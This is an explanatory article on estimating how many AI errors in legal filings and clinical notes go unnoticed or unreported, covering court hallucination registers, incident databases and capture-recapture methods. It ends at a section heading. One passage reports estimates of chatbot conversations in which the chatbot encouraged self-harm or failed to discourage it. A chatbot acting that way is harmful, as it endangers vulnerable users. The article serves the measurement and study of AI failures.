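# Estimating how many AI errors go undetected in professional work

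## Why counts of reported AI errors do not give an error rate

Lawyers, doctors and other professionals use generative AI, software that produces text on request, to draft documents such as court briefs and clinical notes. Some of that work contains AI errors, meaning wrong statements, omissions or actions that an AI system produced and that remain at a stated stage, such as the filed brief or the signed note. Colleagues, opponents or patients notice some of these errors but report fewer, and only some of those reports end up in a public record. Anyone who wants to know how often AI goes wrong in practice therefore has to estimate how many errors are missing from that record.

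Court filings illustrate the problem well because judges publish their reasons and outsiders can collect them. When asked for legal authority, a language model sometimes cites a decision that no court ever gave, with a plausible page number and party names, which lawyers call a hallucination. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer based in Paris, began a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinations. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

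An error rate is the number of errors that occurred, including those nobody caught, divided by the number of pieces of AI-assisted work in which an error could have occurred. The database contains neither number, and Charlotin does not claim that it does.

### What Charlotin counts

On the database page *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin explains that a case qualifies if a court or tribunal explicitly found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, and if the decision discusses the use of AI more than in passing. An opponent's allegation alone is generally not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, and calls this a judgment call. Charlotin also states that the database does not track all fake citations or all AI use in court filings.

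So the unit is a decision, and a single decision can cover many errors. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, we count a filing with at least one AI error as one error.

Other registers have different criteria for inclusion. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, had 100 British entries by late October 2026. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) explains that these include confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, and that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Totals differ even for the same country. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put Charlotin's American count at 1,058 cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had attached their warnings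 about suspect citations to 889 and 797 cases. Some of these registers lack cases that others hold, or their keepers disagree about what qualifies, and probably both are true.

### From error to record

An error is counted in any of these totals only if someone notices it, someone reports it, and the keeper of a register records it, as happened with the error in *Mata*.

The error occurred when lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca used ChatGPT for research and filed a submission that cited at least six non-existent decisions, among them "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". Opposing counsel and the court noticed the problem and challenged the citations. The report, as the term is used here, was the written decision of 22 June 2023, in which Judge P. Kevin Castel described the fabrications and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Lexis and Westlaw published the decision within days, and Charlotin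 added it to a database created almost two years later.

An AI error in a court filing may never be reported, because opponents do not always check citations, and those who find errors do not always tell the judge. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, the court sanctioned the party that had filed fabricated citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees, because that side should have caught the errors itself. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from a company that sells software to law firms, relays the story of a lawyer who found invented citations in an opponent's brief and wrote to the opponent privately. The opponent threatened sanctions, then refiled a corrected brief about a week later without acknowledging the errors. If the story is accurate, both lawyers knew about the invented citations, but no court ever wrote about them.

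In symbols, let N be the number of errors that occurred and R the number on record. Then

R = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where p₁ is the share of errors that someone notices, p₂ the share of noticed errors that someone reports, and p₃ the share of reported errors that reach the register. Each share applies only to the errors that survived the stage before. The equation is pure bookkeeping. It holds whatever the errors are like, provided every entry in the register is a real AI error (a human being can also invent a citation, so some entries may not be). Turned round, it gives N = R / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃), and the trouble is plain: R is known and none of the three shares is.

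The table shows how much room that leaves. Every number in it is invented, and in every row the register holds exactly 1,000 errors.

| Invented scenario | Noticed (p₁) | Reported (p₂) | Recorded (p₃) | Total errors (N) | Undetected | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 50% | 20,000 | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| C | 80% | 25% | 25% | 20,000 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
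| D | 20% | 20% | 10% | 250,000 | 200,000 | 49,000 |

No share looks absurd on its own, but the total in scenario D is fifty times the total in A because three moderate losses are multiplied together.

Scenarios B and C have equal totals, but most of their missing errors are missing for different reasons. An undetected error is one that nobody in a position to act on it has noticed. An unreported error is one that someone noticed but that reached no register, either because that person kept quiet or because the report was not passed on. In B most of the missing errors are undetected, so asking lawyers about them would be useless because the lawyers never saw them. In C most are unreported, so a confidential questionnaire might reveal thousands. Better checking would help in B but would do much less in C, where people already notice four errors in five.

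### The dark figure

Criminologists faced this problem long before AI. They use the term "dark figure" for events that happened but appear in no record, whether undetected or unreported. The German word for it, *Dunkelziffer*, goes back to 1908. The classic English treatment, *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967), defines it as occurrences that count as crime by some criteria but that the agency supplying the statistics has not registered.

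Adolphe Quetelet, the nineteenth-century founder of modern social statistics, assumed that the ratio of recorded to unrecorded crime was roughly constant (Haverkamp 2020, *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime*). If he was right, police figures were too low, but scholars could still use them to tell whether crime was rising or falling. Researchers did not refute his assumption until the middle of the twentieth century.

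Robert gives Charlotin's quarterly counts for 2026 as 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which may well be right. But the count would also have fallen from 462 to 376 with no change in the number of errors if the share of noticed errors that judges wrote about had dropped from 50% to 41% (invented figures), perhaps because the subject was no longer new. Delays in adding cases to the database could also explain the decline. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database and go by date of decision, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, but it held only 712 at the end of December 2025. More than 200 older decisions would then have been added since, and more decisions from the recent quarters will presumably be added later.

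Biderman and Reiss argued that when a new method is used to explore the dark figure, which events it selects matters more than how much it reveals. A survey of victims uncovers only what people remember, regard as a crime and are willing to mention. Haverkamp therefore separates a relative dark figure, which surveys can reveal, from an absolute one, made up of events that those involved do not perceive as crimes, do not remember or will not disclose to anyone. This distinction only roughly matches the one between unreported and undetected errors. If a lawyer knows about an error and hides it even from an anonymous survey, the error belongs to Haverkamp's absolute dark figure, although it is unreported rather than undetected.

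### Two readings of the court counts

People draw opposite conclusions from the same court decisions. Some think the numbers are tiny. Clio compares about 955 documented American cases with the roughly 40 million that the docket service Docket Alarm lists as filed since January 2023, a rate of one in about 41,000, or 0.002 percent. Those cases contain some 200 million filings, so the rate per filing would be even lower. Clio has an interest in lawyers feeling comfortable with legal AI, but Charlotin, who has no obvious reason to play down the database he is known for, also tends to see the number as small. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert.

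Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had argued the opposite in March 2025 in a Volokh Conspiracy post, *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material*. A Westlaw search had found eleven opinions in a month, a rate of over 100 a year, and Volokh thought these were probably a small fraction of the total. Eight came from federal trial courts, two from state appeal courts and only one from a state trial court. State trial courts hear the overwhelming majority of American cases, but their opinions rarely reach Westlaw. Volokh inferred that judges in those courts had probably noticed and mentioned many more hallucinations in opinions that were not on Westlaw, and that still more had gone unmentioned or unnoticed.

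A year later, The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) broke the argument into three parts: many hallucinations go unnoticed, many that are noticed are not mentioned in any decision, and most decisions come from state trial courts and are not posted where Charlotin or anyone else can easily find them. These correspond to p₁, p₂ and p₃. Another post that spring, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026), adds a reason for the third. Most state trial rulings give only the result, with no detailed written order, so there is often no text to search.

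Volokh has good evidence for that last loss. In the UNC Law Library's figures, federal courts account for about two thirds of Charlotin's American cases and about four fifths of Westlaw's, although they hear a small minority of all litigation. People in state courts might use AI less or check it better, but nobody has given a reason to expect a difference of that size, and the missing paper trail easily explains it. There is no comparable evidence for p₁. It is plausible that many errors escape everyone's notice, but the counts are not evidence for or against this because they exclude errors that nobody noticed.

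Clio also concedes a second weakness in the "tiny" reading, which is that the 40 million cases include those in which nobody used AI. Nobody knows the true denominator, and the error rate depends heavily on it. To illustrate with invented figures, if half of the 40 million cases involved AI-assisted filings and half of all errors were recorded, the 955 recorded cases would imply 1,910 errors in 20 million cases, or about one in 10,000. If AI played a part in only 5% of cases and 5% of errors were recorded, there would be 19,100 errors in 2 million cases, or close to one in 100. The recorded count is the same in both calculations but the rates differ a hundredfold, so Clio and Volokh could both accept every entry in Charlotin's database and still disagree about the error rate.

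Laboratory tests of the models do not give an error rate for finished work either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight successive free-tier ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 resulting citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o release of 2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These percentages are per citation rather than per document, and they describe raw drafts. Nobody knows how many lawyers are careful enough to delete false citations before filing.

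Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a suggestion by Oliver Roberts that American courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office, to show how common the problem is. Central reporting would improve the register by raising p₃, perhaps by a lot in any court it covered. It would still miss errors that a judge noticed and let pass, and errors that no one saw.

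### Ways to estimate what is missing

Estimating the rest takes information from outside the count, which several methods can provide. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two sources, which can be any lists or processes that find some of the errors. If both sources keep finding the same errors, few are probably left. With three or more sources, statisticians can also test whether being found by one makes an error more likely to be found by another, which would make the simple calculation unreliable. A random audit closely checks work chosen by chance, so it can find errors that nobody suspected. Comparison with the years before AI shows how far errors have risen above the level that people produced unaided. Planting errors in work under review measures how often reviewers catch them, which is p₁ for that kind of error. Surveys modelled on crime surveys ask a sample of professionals,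 clients or patients what happened to them, including what they never reported. If someone has recorded how hard people look for errors, changes in that effort can help separate a rise in errors from a rise in detection.

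## Deciding what counts as one error and matching records between sources

All of these methods require people to agree on what counts as one error, and they easily disagree. In July 2025 a Nebraska lawyer filed an appeal brief in a divorce case, *Prososki v. Regan*, that was full of false legal authority. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (2026) reported 57 errors in 63 citations. The Nebraska Supreme Court, in the opinion published as FindLaw's *Prososki v. Regan*, grouped the problems by authority in a chart with 20 entries. A register of court decisions, such as Charlotin's, would count the whole brief as one case. Each total is correct for its own unit, but the totals can't sensibly be compared.

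### What to settle before counting

An estimate depends on five choices: the type of error, the stage of the work at which it counts, the unit, the period and the denominator. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for making such choices explicit, a question that names a subject, an opportunity for harm, a countable event and a timeframe. For legal work, all five choices would be settled by the question "Among appeal briefs filed in Nebraska in 2025 that lawyers drafted with generative AI, how many cited at least one non-existent case?"

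The stage at which errors are counted matters because people correct some of them along the way. In an invented example, an AI system drafts 1,000 clinical notes and 200 contain an error. Doctors correct 120 of these before signing, and 3 of the remaining 80 lead to wrong treatment that harms the patient. The error rate is 20% for drafts, 8% for signed notes and 0.3% for harm to patients. An audit of signed notes and a file of patient harms would overlap little even if both were complete, because most errors in signed notes harm nobody.

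The choice of unit matters most when errors cluster, as they did in *Prososki*. If 100 briefs have 63 citations each and 57 of those citations are wrong, the citation error rate is 0.9%. But 1% of briefs are affected if all the errors are in one brief, and 57% are affected if the errors are spread across 57 briefs. The document is usually the better unit for estimating how often lawyers file unchecked work, and the citation is usually better for estimating how much checking judges face. Medicine has a similar problem when a doctor copies one wrong sentence into five later notes, which creates five more faulty documents but affects only one patient.

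Sources may date the same error differently. The lawyer in *Prososki* filed the brief on 31 July 2025 and the court ruled in March 2026, so the error belongs to 2025 by filing date and to 2026 by ruling date. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, dates a faulty brief by lawyers for the businessman Mike Lindell to February 2025, when they filed it. A register of decisions would normally use the ruling date. The filing date is better for an error rate because it places the error in the same period as the other work people were doing with AI at the time.

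### Five kinds of false citation

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, whose ChatGPT tests were described earlier, also sorted citation errors into five types, based on court filings. The table gives their types and examples, and adds what someone would need to check each type.

| Type | What is wrong | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case | A Nevada plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | An index of cases |
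| Case name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different real cases | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | An index that shows both name and reference |
| Incorrect pincite | The case is right but the page is wrong | An Ohio court warned a lawyer who had given no page numbers | The text with its original page numbers |
| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words are not in the case | A plaintiff attributed a sentence to *Chambers v. NASCO* that is not in it | The full text |
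| Content misrepresentation | The case does not support the point | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation that it does not contain | Someone to read the case and judge |

The example of an incorrect pincite is weak because the page number is missing rather than wrong. A single citation can also contain several types of error. The *Prososki* brief, for example, cited a "Kennedy v. Kennedy" with a reference that did not fit, quotations that did not exist and a holding that the real case of that name does not contain. Adding up the errors of each type can therefore give a total larger than the number of citations.

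In their experiment with ChatGPT, Liu and colleagues counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names, and call the result a conservative lower bound. The Nebraska court's chart gives some idea of how much such a definition can leave out. The court labelled 4 of the 20 entries as fictitious cases and another 6 as incorrect citations. The other 10 were real cases, statutes or court rules to which the lawyer had attached invented quotations or unsupported claims. Counting only fictitious cases and incorrect citations would therefore miss half the entries, and counting only fictitious cases would miss 16. These proportions come from a single brief and may differ elsewhere.

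The errors that a narrow definition excludes are also harder to notice. An opponent can find out within a minute that a case doesn't exist by searching for the reference in a database, but spotting a misrepresented holding requires knowing what the case decided. AI checking tools also find some types of error much more easily than others. Registers therefore probably contain too many non-existent cases relative to misrepresented ones, although nobody can tell the size of the imbalance from the registers alone.

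Citation types also leave out some errors in legal work. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. A study of AI errors in court filings would have to include this, though one limited to false citations would be right to leave it out.

### The medical counterpart

AI scribes are systems that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's clinical note. Errors in these notes fall into omissions, insertions and hallucinations. The last two terms overlap in ordinary use, so anyone counting errors needs a rule for telling them apart. One workable rule is to call added material an insertion if it comes from a source other than the consultation, such as a template or an older record, and a hallucination if it has no source.

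In a hypothetical consultation, a patient mentions chest pain and says that she has stopped taking aspirin. The AI draft leaves out the aspirin, which is an omission. It includes a line from last year's record saying that she does not smoke, which is an insertion because nobody discussed smoking. It also describes a heart examination that the doctor never performed, which is a hallucination.

If the note records an examination that never happened, the doctor may well notice, because the doctor knows it did not happen. Missing aspirin is harder to notice, and a reviewer can't find the omission without a recording or transcript. Reviewers also have to judge what belonged in the note, since it shouldn't include every remark. If two studies judge this differently, their omission rates will differ even when the AI system performs identically. Reviewers can reduce the disagreement by listing the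 facts that could affect care before they read the note.

### Establishing that AI made the error

A false statement is an AI error only if an AI system produced it, and courts often don't need to find out whether one did. In *Prososki*, the lawyer denied using AI and blamed a cracked laptop screen and filing the wrong draft. The court wrote that its analysis was the same either way, since a lawyer must check citations wherever they come from. The lawyer later admitted in an affidavit to drafting the brief with generative AI, according to Divorce.law, which cites a report by the television station WOWT.

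In another Nebraska case, *State v. Smith*, the origin of two fictitious citations is still unresolved. The state's Supreme Court dealt with them in a criminal appeal on 4 December 2026. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and could not explain how they got into the brief, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of it. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court did not determine where the citations came from. A tracker run by the firm Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 AI incidents and named generative AI as the system involved, although its published rules exclude judgments that leave the origin of false citations open. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial, so that information was available when the case was classified.

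Most of the other evidence lies somewhere between an admission and a guess:

- In Ohio, the state Supreme Court suspended a lawyer over four cases that Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes as AI hallucinations.
- In *Hill v. Oklahoma*, a federal judge wrote that the lawyer may have used AI or else had produced "exceptionally sloppy work". Charlotin lists the AI tool as "Implied".
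- A Florida lawyer told a grievance committee that he might have used AI, and Charlotin lists the tool as "Unidentified".
- The judge in the Lindell case blamed either improper use of AI or gross carelessness, according to the AI Incident Database.
- The AI Incident Database's *AI research tool developers* page includes a report by the consultancy KPMG in which only five of 45 citations accurately matched their sources. The extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed.

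Excluding every doubtful record would have removed *Prososki* in March 2026, apparently wrongly, but including them all would count some human errors as AI errors. It seems better to grade each record by its evidence of AI use and calculate the estimate twice, once with a strict count and once with a broad one. In a hypothetical register of 1,000 cases, someone admitted or established AI use in 600, judges inferred it in 250, and the origin of 150 is unknown. The strict count is 600 and the broad count is 1,000. If the estimate holds up only with the broad count, it depends on guesses about whether AI wrote the material.

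AI errors can also go uncounted when nobody recognises the harm as an AI failure. Mengesha and colleagues describe attribution as one of the filters between an event and an incident database. Most judges now think of AI at once when they see a non-existent case, but a wrong page number looks like a typing mistake, so even a person who notices it may never report it as an AI error. Analysts can avoid this problem by counting all false citations, whatever their origin, and comparing the total with the level before AI. That level was not zero, since Liu and colleagues cite a 2009 American filing that contained a made-up citation.

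### Finding a denominator

The denominator is hard to establish because lawyers and doctors seldom have a reason to say they used AI. Mengesha and colleagues write that for most types of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public.

Their case study, which concerns chatbot users rather than professionals, shows why the effort is worthwhile. They estimated how many conversations American users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They combined ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic, the American share of its users and OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They arrived at roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, even though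 the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

The denominator in that calculation could easily be wrong. Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15% that OpenAI published in October 2025 to both years and to every company's chatbots. The threefold growth therefore reflects only growth in users, and would be wrong if users' habits had changed. For worse cases, their method sensibly has the analyst give no estimate if experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

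Usage surveys provide some of the missing information. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information, twice the previous year's share. But such surveys count people, and an error rate for professional work requires a count of documents. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 lawyers each file 20 briefs a year, 40% of them use AI for drafting, and those who do use it for a quarter of their briefs. The denominator is 1,000 × 20 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 2,000 briefs. If they use it for half their briefs instead, the denominator doubles and the same number of errors gives half the error rate. A survey with only the question "Do you use AI?" doesn't measure the share of briefs drafted with it. Some respondents will also hide use that their firm forbids, or not realise that their research software contains AI.

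Disclosure rules could produce a direct count of documents. Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks such rules, reports that since December 2024 the federal trial court in Nebraska has required a certificate with every brief. The lawyer must state either that no generative AI was used or that a human signatory verified the result. Counting the certificates would give a denominator for that court, or at least a lower limit. The count depends on honesty, though, and the lawyer in *Prososki*, a state case, denied AI use even to the Supreme Court. If careless users are also the most likely to conceal their use, the numerator will include their errors but the denominator will omit their briefs, and the rate will look too high.

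If none of this is available, analysts can divide by the total number of cases, as Clio did. The result may be what a court administrator wants to know, but it doesn't measure the risk of using AI.

### Two incident databases compared

These choices affect the counts in the two best-known public databases of AI failures. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 14,530 entries, almost ten times as many.

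Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The OECD counts 9,218 incidents, in which AI led directly or indirectly to harm, and 5,312 hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm but has no separate category for hazards. Leaving out the hazards closes about 40% of the gap, but the OECD's incident count is still more than six times the AI Incident Database's.

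Much of the remainder probably comes from how the two organisations collect entries. People submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which of them describe the same incident. The OECD groups news articles within a rolling four-day window and uses language models to sort the clusters, so a later article on the same event can become a new entry. Some entries also cover a general trend. The OECD has one entry for *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025), which covers many American cases, and one for *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), which covers a single filing by one law firm.

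Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots and self-harm. The OECD monitor had 77 matching American entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend stories. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches, six of which were individual cases. The OECD monitor is the larger database but contained fewer distinct cases of this kind, although the two searches used slightly different filters. A single entry in the AI Incident Database can also cover many instances of harm. Its 12 matches represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, nearly all of them from two entries about whole platforms.

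A third collection, AIAAIC, defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public. One of its entries concerns scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene (2025) judged in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that this did not meet the OECD's definition at the time. If an event is eligible for only one of two databases, its absence from the other is not evidence that anyone overlooked it. Researchers comparing two databases should first apply one definition to both and drop the entries that do not meet it.

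### Matching records step by step

Capture-recapture requires knowing which errors appear in both sources, such as a register of court decisions and an incident database. Such sources rarely share an identification number.

Matching records begins with choosing which fields to compare. Agarwal and Nene found only six that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had in common: identification number, headline, description, date, deployer and developer. The identification number is useless for matching because each database assigns its own. For court filings, the court, docket number, lawyer's name and filing date are far better. The false citation itself may be the best field, because two unrelated briefs will seldom contain the same invented case, though two lawyers who asked the same model a similar question could conceivably get the same one.

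Noting where each record came from also matters, because some lists take records from others. By May 2024 AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and Liu and colleagues merged Charlotin's cases into their list. Matches that result from copying can't be used to estimate how likely two separate searches are to find the same error.

The analyst removes duplicates before comparing sources. The *Prososki* brief led to a ruling in March 2026 and a suspension in April, and a database built from news could easily list each as a separate record. The analyst merges such records into one per brief, or per whatever unit is being counted, and keeps the earliest reliable date. The analyst also splits trend stories into the cases they name and sets aside any story that names none, because it cannot be matched with other records.

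Next, the analyst scores candidate pairs. The standard method goes back to a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. For each field, let m be the chance that two records agree if they describe the same event, and u the chance that they agree if they describe different events. Agreement adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative.

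| Field | m | u | If it agrees | If it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Court | 0.90 | 0.05 | +4.2 | −3.2 |
| Month of filing | 0.80 | 0.04 | +4.3 | −2.3 |

A pair of records that agrees on everything scores 15.1. A pair with the same surname and court but a different month scores 8.5, and one with the same court and month but a different surname scores 4.2.

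The score needed to accept a match depends on the number of possible pairs. A register of 1,000 cases and a database of 200 can form 200,000 pairs, of which at most 200, or one in 1,000, are true matches. Since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000, a pair needs a score of about 10 to have an even chance of being a true match. The pair with 15.1 is therefore about 97% likely to be a match, and the pair with 8.5 only about 26%, although it looks convincing. Adding the field scores assumes that the fields agree or differ independently. Lawyers mostly appear in the same few courts, so surname and court partly repeat the same information and the true probabilities are somewhat lower.

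For pairs whose scores fall in the uncertain middle range, two people read the underlying documents separately, decide whether both records describe the same error, and discuss any pairs on which they disagree. They should also check a sample of the pairs that were accepted or rejected automatically based on their scores, since bad values of m and u would otherwise go unnoticed.

Language models can shorten this work but are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that models occasionally hallucinate details when classifying incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that a model's classifications on two questions differed from those of several people about as much as the people's differed from one another, but the researchers consider the test too small to prove much. Some pairs will stay doubtful whether a person or a model reviews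 them. A missed match makes the estimated total too high and a false match makes it too low, so the analyst can run the estimate once with all the doubtful pairs as matches and once with none.

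## Estimating missed errors from the overlap of two sources

Capture-recapture began as a way of counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and later make a second catch. If a third of the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably took about a third of all the fish in the lake. The same reasoning works for errors if two people or organisations look for them separately. An error that both find is like a marked fish in the second catch.

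### The Lincoln-Petersen estimate

In an invented example, a hospital wants to know how many AI errors remained in the clinical notes that its doctors signed in one month. Its pharmacists found 120 errors in those notes. Its medical coders, who translate notes into billing codes, found 90. Both groups found 30 of the same errors.

The pharmacists found 30 of the 90 errors that the coders found, or one in three. If they were just as good at finding the errors that the coders missed, they found a third of all errors. They found 120, so the total is about 360. Starting from the coders gives the same answer, since they found 30 of the 120 errors that the pharmacists found, or a quarter, and 90 is a quarter of 360.

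In symbols, let N be the total, n₁ and n₂ the lengths of the two lists, and m the number of errors on both. The pharmacists find a share n₁/N of all errors and the coders a share n₂/N. If the two searches are independent, the expected overlap is N × (n₁/N) × (n₂/N), which simplifies to n₁n₂/N. Setting this equal to m and solving for N gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 120 × 90 / 30 = 360

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, after two biologists who worked on animal counts. They still use the idea today. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) derives the formula this way, then extends it to estimate deaths in the Gaza war.

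| | Coders found it | Coders missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists found it | 30 | 90 |
| Pharmacists missed it | 60 | unknown |

Together, the pharmacists and coders found 180 different errors (30 + 90 + 60), so the estimate of 360 implies that both groups missed another 180. The unknown cell can also be calculated directly, as 90 × 60 / 30 = 180.

### Chapman's correction and the margin of error

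The size of the overlap is partly luck. With 25 errors in common the estimate would have been 432, and with 35 it would have been 309. An overlap that is too small by five raises the estimate by 72, while one that is too large by five lowers it by only 51, so over many repetitions the Lincoln-Petersen estimate comes out slightly too high. With no overlap at all, it requires division by zero. Chapman's correction, from 1951, deals with both problems by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

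N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 121 × 91 / 31 − 1 ≈ 354

The usual formula for its variance is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)] = 121 × 91 × 90 × 60 / (31² × 32) ≈ 1,934

The square root of that is a standard error of about 44, so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 354, is 268 to 440. Subtracting the 180 errors already found leaves an estimated 88 to 260 that the hospital's staff missed.

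*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a real example with the same overlap. Two automated searches of 2,000 prediction markets flagged 49 and 56 of them, with 30 in common, which gives an estimate of 91 and an interval of 78 to 104. The interval is much narrower than the hospital's because the searches shared more than half of each list, which left less to estimate. The paper warns that the two searches tend to find the same markets, which makes the estimate too low, and treats the result only as a diagnostic.

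Small lists can also produce a wide interval that includes impossible values. If the hospital's lists had held 12 and 9 errors, with 3 in common, Chapman's estimate would be 31.5 and the interval 13 to 50, even though the staff would already have found 18 different errors.

The interval allows only for chance, and the true number can lie far outside it if any of the method's five assumptions is wrong. The set of errors must stay the same throughout both searches. The analyst must match the records correctly. Being found by one source must not change an error's chance of being found by the other. At least one source must be equally likely to find every error. Every error must be detectable by at least one of the sources.

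### Errors corrected between the two checks

Pharmacists who see a wrong dose in a note will ask the doctor to correct it, and then the coders can't find it. Suppose there are 360 errors and the pharmacists find 120, but doctors correct 60 of those before the coders begin. The coders find a quarter of the 300 that remain, which is 75. Only 15 of these are also on the pharmacists' list, so the estimate is 120 × 75 / 15 = 600. The early corrections have made the estimate two thirds higher than the true number.

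The same thing happens in court when an opponent's letter leads a lawyer to refile a corrected brief, as in the story that Clio relayed. A judge who reads only the new brief cannot find the old errors. Anyone who compared opponents' letters with judges' decisions would therefore find too little overlap and overestimate the total number of errors.

Giving both checkers the same frozen copy, such as the brief as first filed or the note as first signed, lets the second checker find errors that the first also found. If someone has removed the first checker's errors before the second check, the analyst needs a different formula. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, distinguish this "serial inspection" from capture-recapture. The simplest version assumes that both checks find the same share of the errors present. The estimated total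 is then n₁² / (n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors found in the first and second checks. If the first check removes 120 errors and the second finds 80 more, the estimated total is 14,400 / 40 = 360. This estimate depends heavily on the second check being as thorough as the first, because a tired checker who finds few errors makes it look as though few are left.

Errors added between the two reviews distort the estimate less than errors corrected between them. If doctors copy wrong sentences into more notes after the pharmacists finish, the estimate roughly matches the number of errors present when the coders looked, which is larger than the number present during the pharmacists' review.

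### Matching mistakes and false entries

Pharmacists and coders may describe the same error so differently that nobody recognises the match. If the analyst misses a fifth of the true matches, the overlap falls from 30 to 24 and the estimated total rises from 360 to 450. The estimated number of errors that both groups missed rises proportionally more, from 180 to 264. Six false matches would instead raise the overlap to 36 and lower the estimated total to 300. A small overlap may therefore mean that both groups missed many errors, or only that the records are too poor to match.

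Gadrich and Katriel propose a method that needs no matching, only the number of errors that each checker found in each document. If both checkers are good, their counts will rise and fall together across documents, because both counts depend on the number of errors actually there. The estimated number of errors per document is the product of the two average counts divided by the covariance of the counts, a measure of how much they vary together. In a simulation of 100 items with an average of 10 defects each, where the checkers found 40% and 70% of the defects, the estimates averaged 10.5 with a standard deviation of about 2.5.

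This would probably work badly for AI errors in court filings. The model assumes that errors are distributed randomly across documents, but one brief in *Prososki* had 57 and most briefs presumably have none. When errors cluster like that, even poor checkers' counts are correlated, because both checkers find many errors in the bad briefs and none in the rest. The formula would then overestimate the share of errors the checkers catch and underestimate the total.

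Matching also doesn't help with entries that are not AI errors. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the number of breast cancer recurrences in Georgia, where some reports of a recurrence were wrong, and warns that such false reports bias the total. Suppose that doctors had typed 20 of the 120 errors on the pharmacists' list without AI, and that the coders had listed none of these 20. The correct estimate is then 100 × 90 / 30 = 300, so the original 360 is too high by a fifth. For court cases, the strict and broad counts suggested earlier would show how much such entries change the estimate.

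### Sources that influence each other

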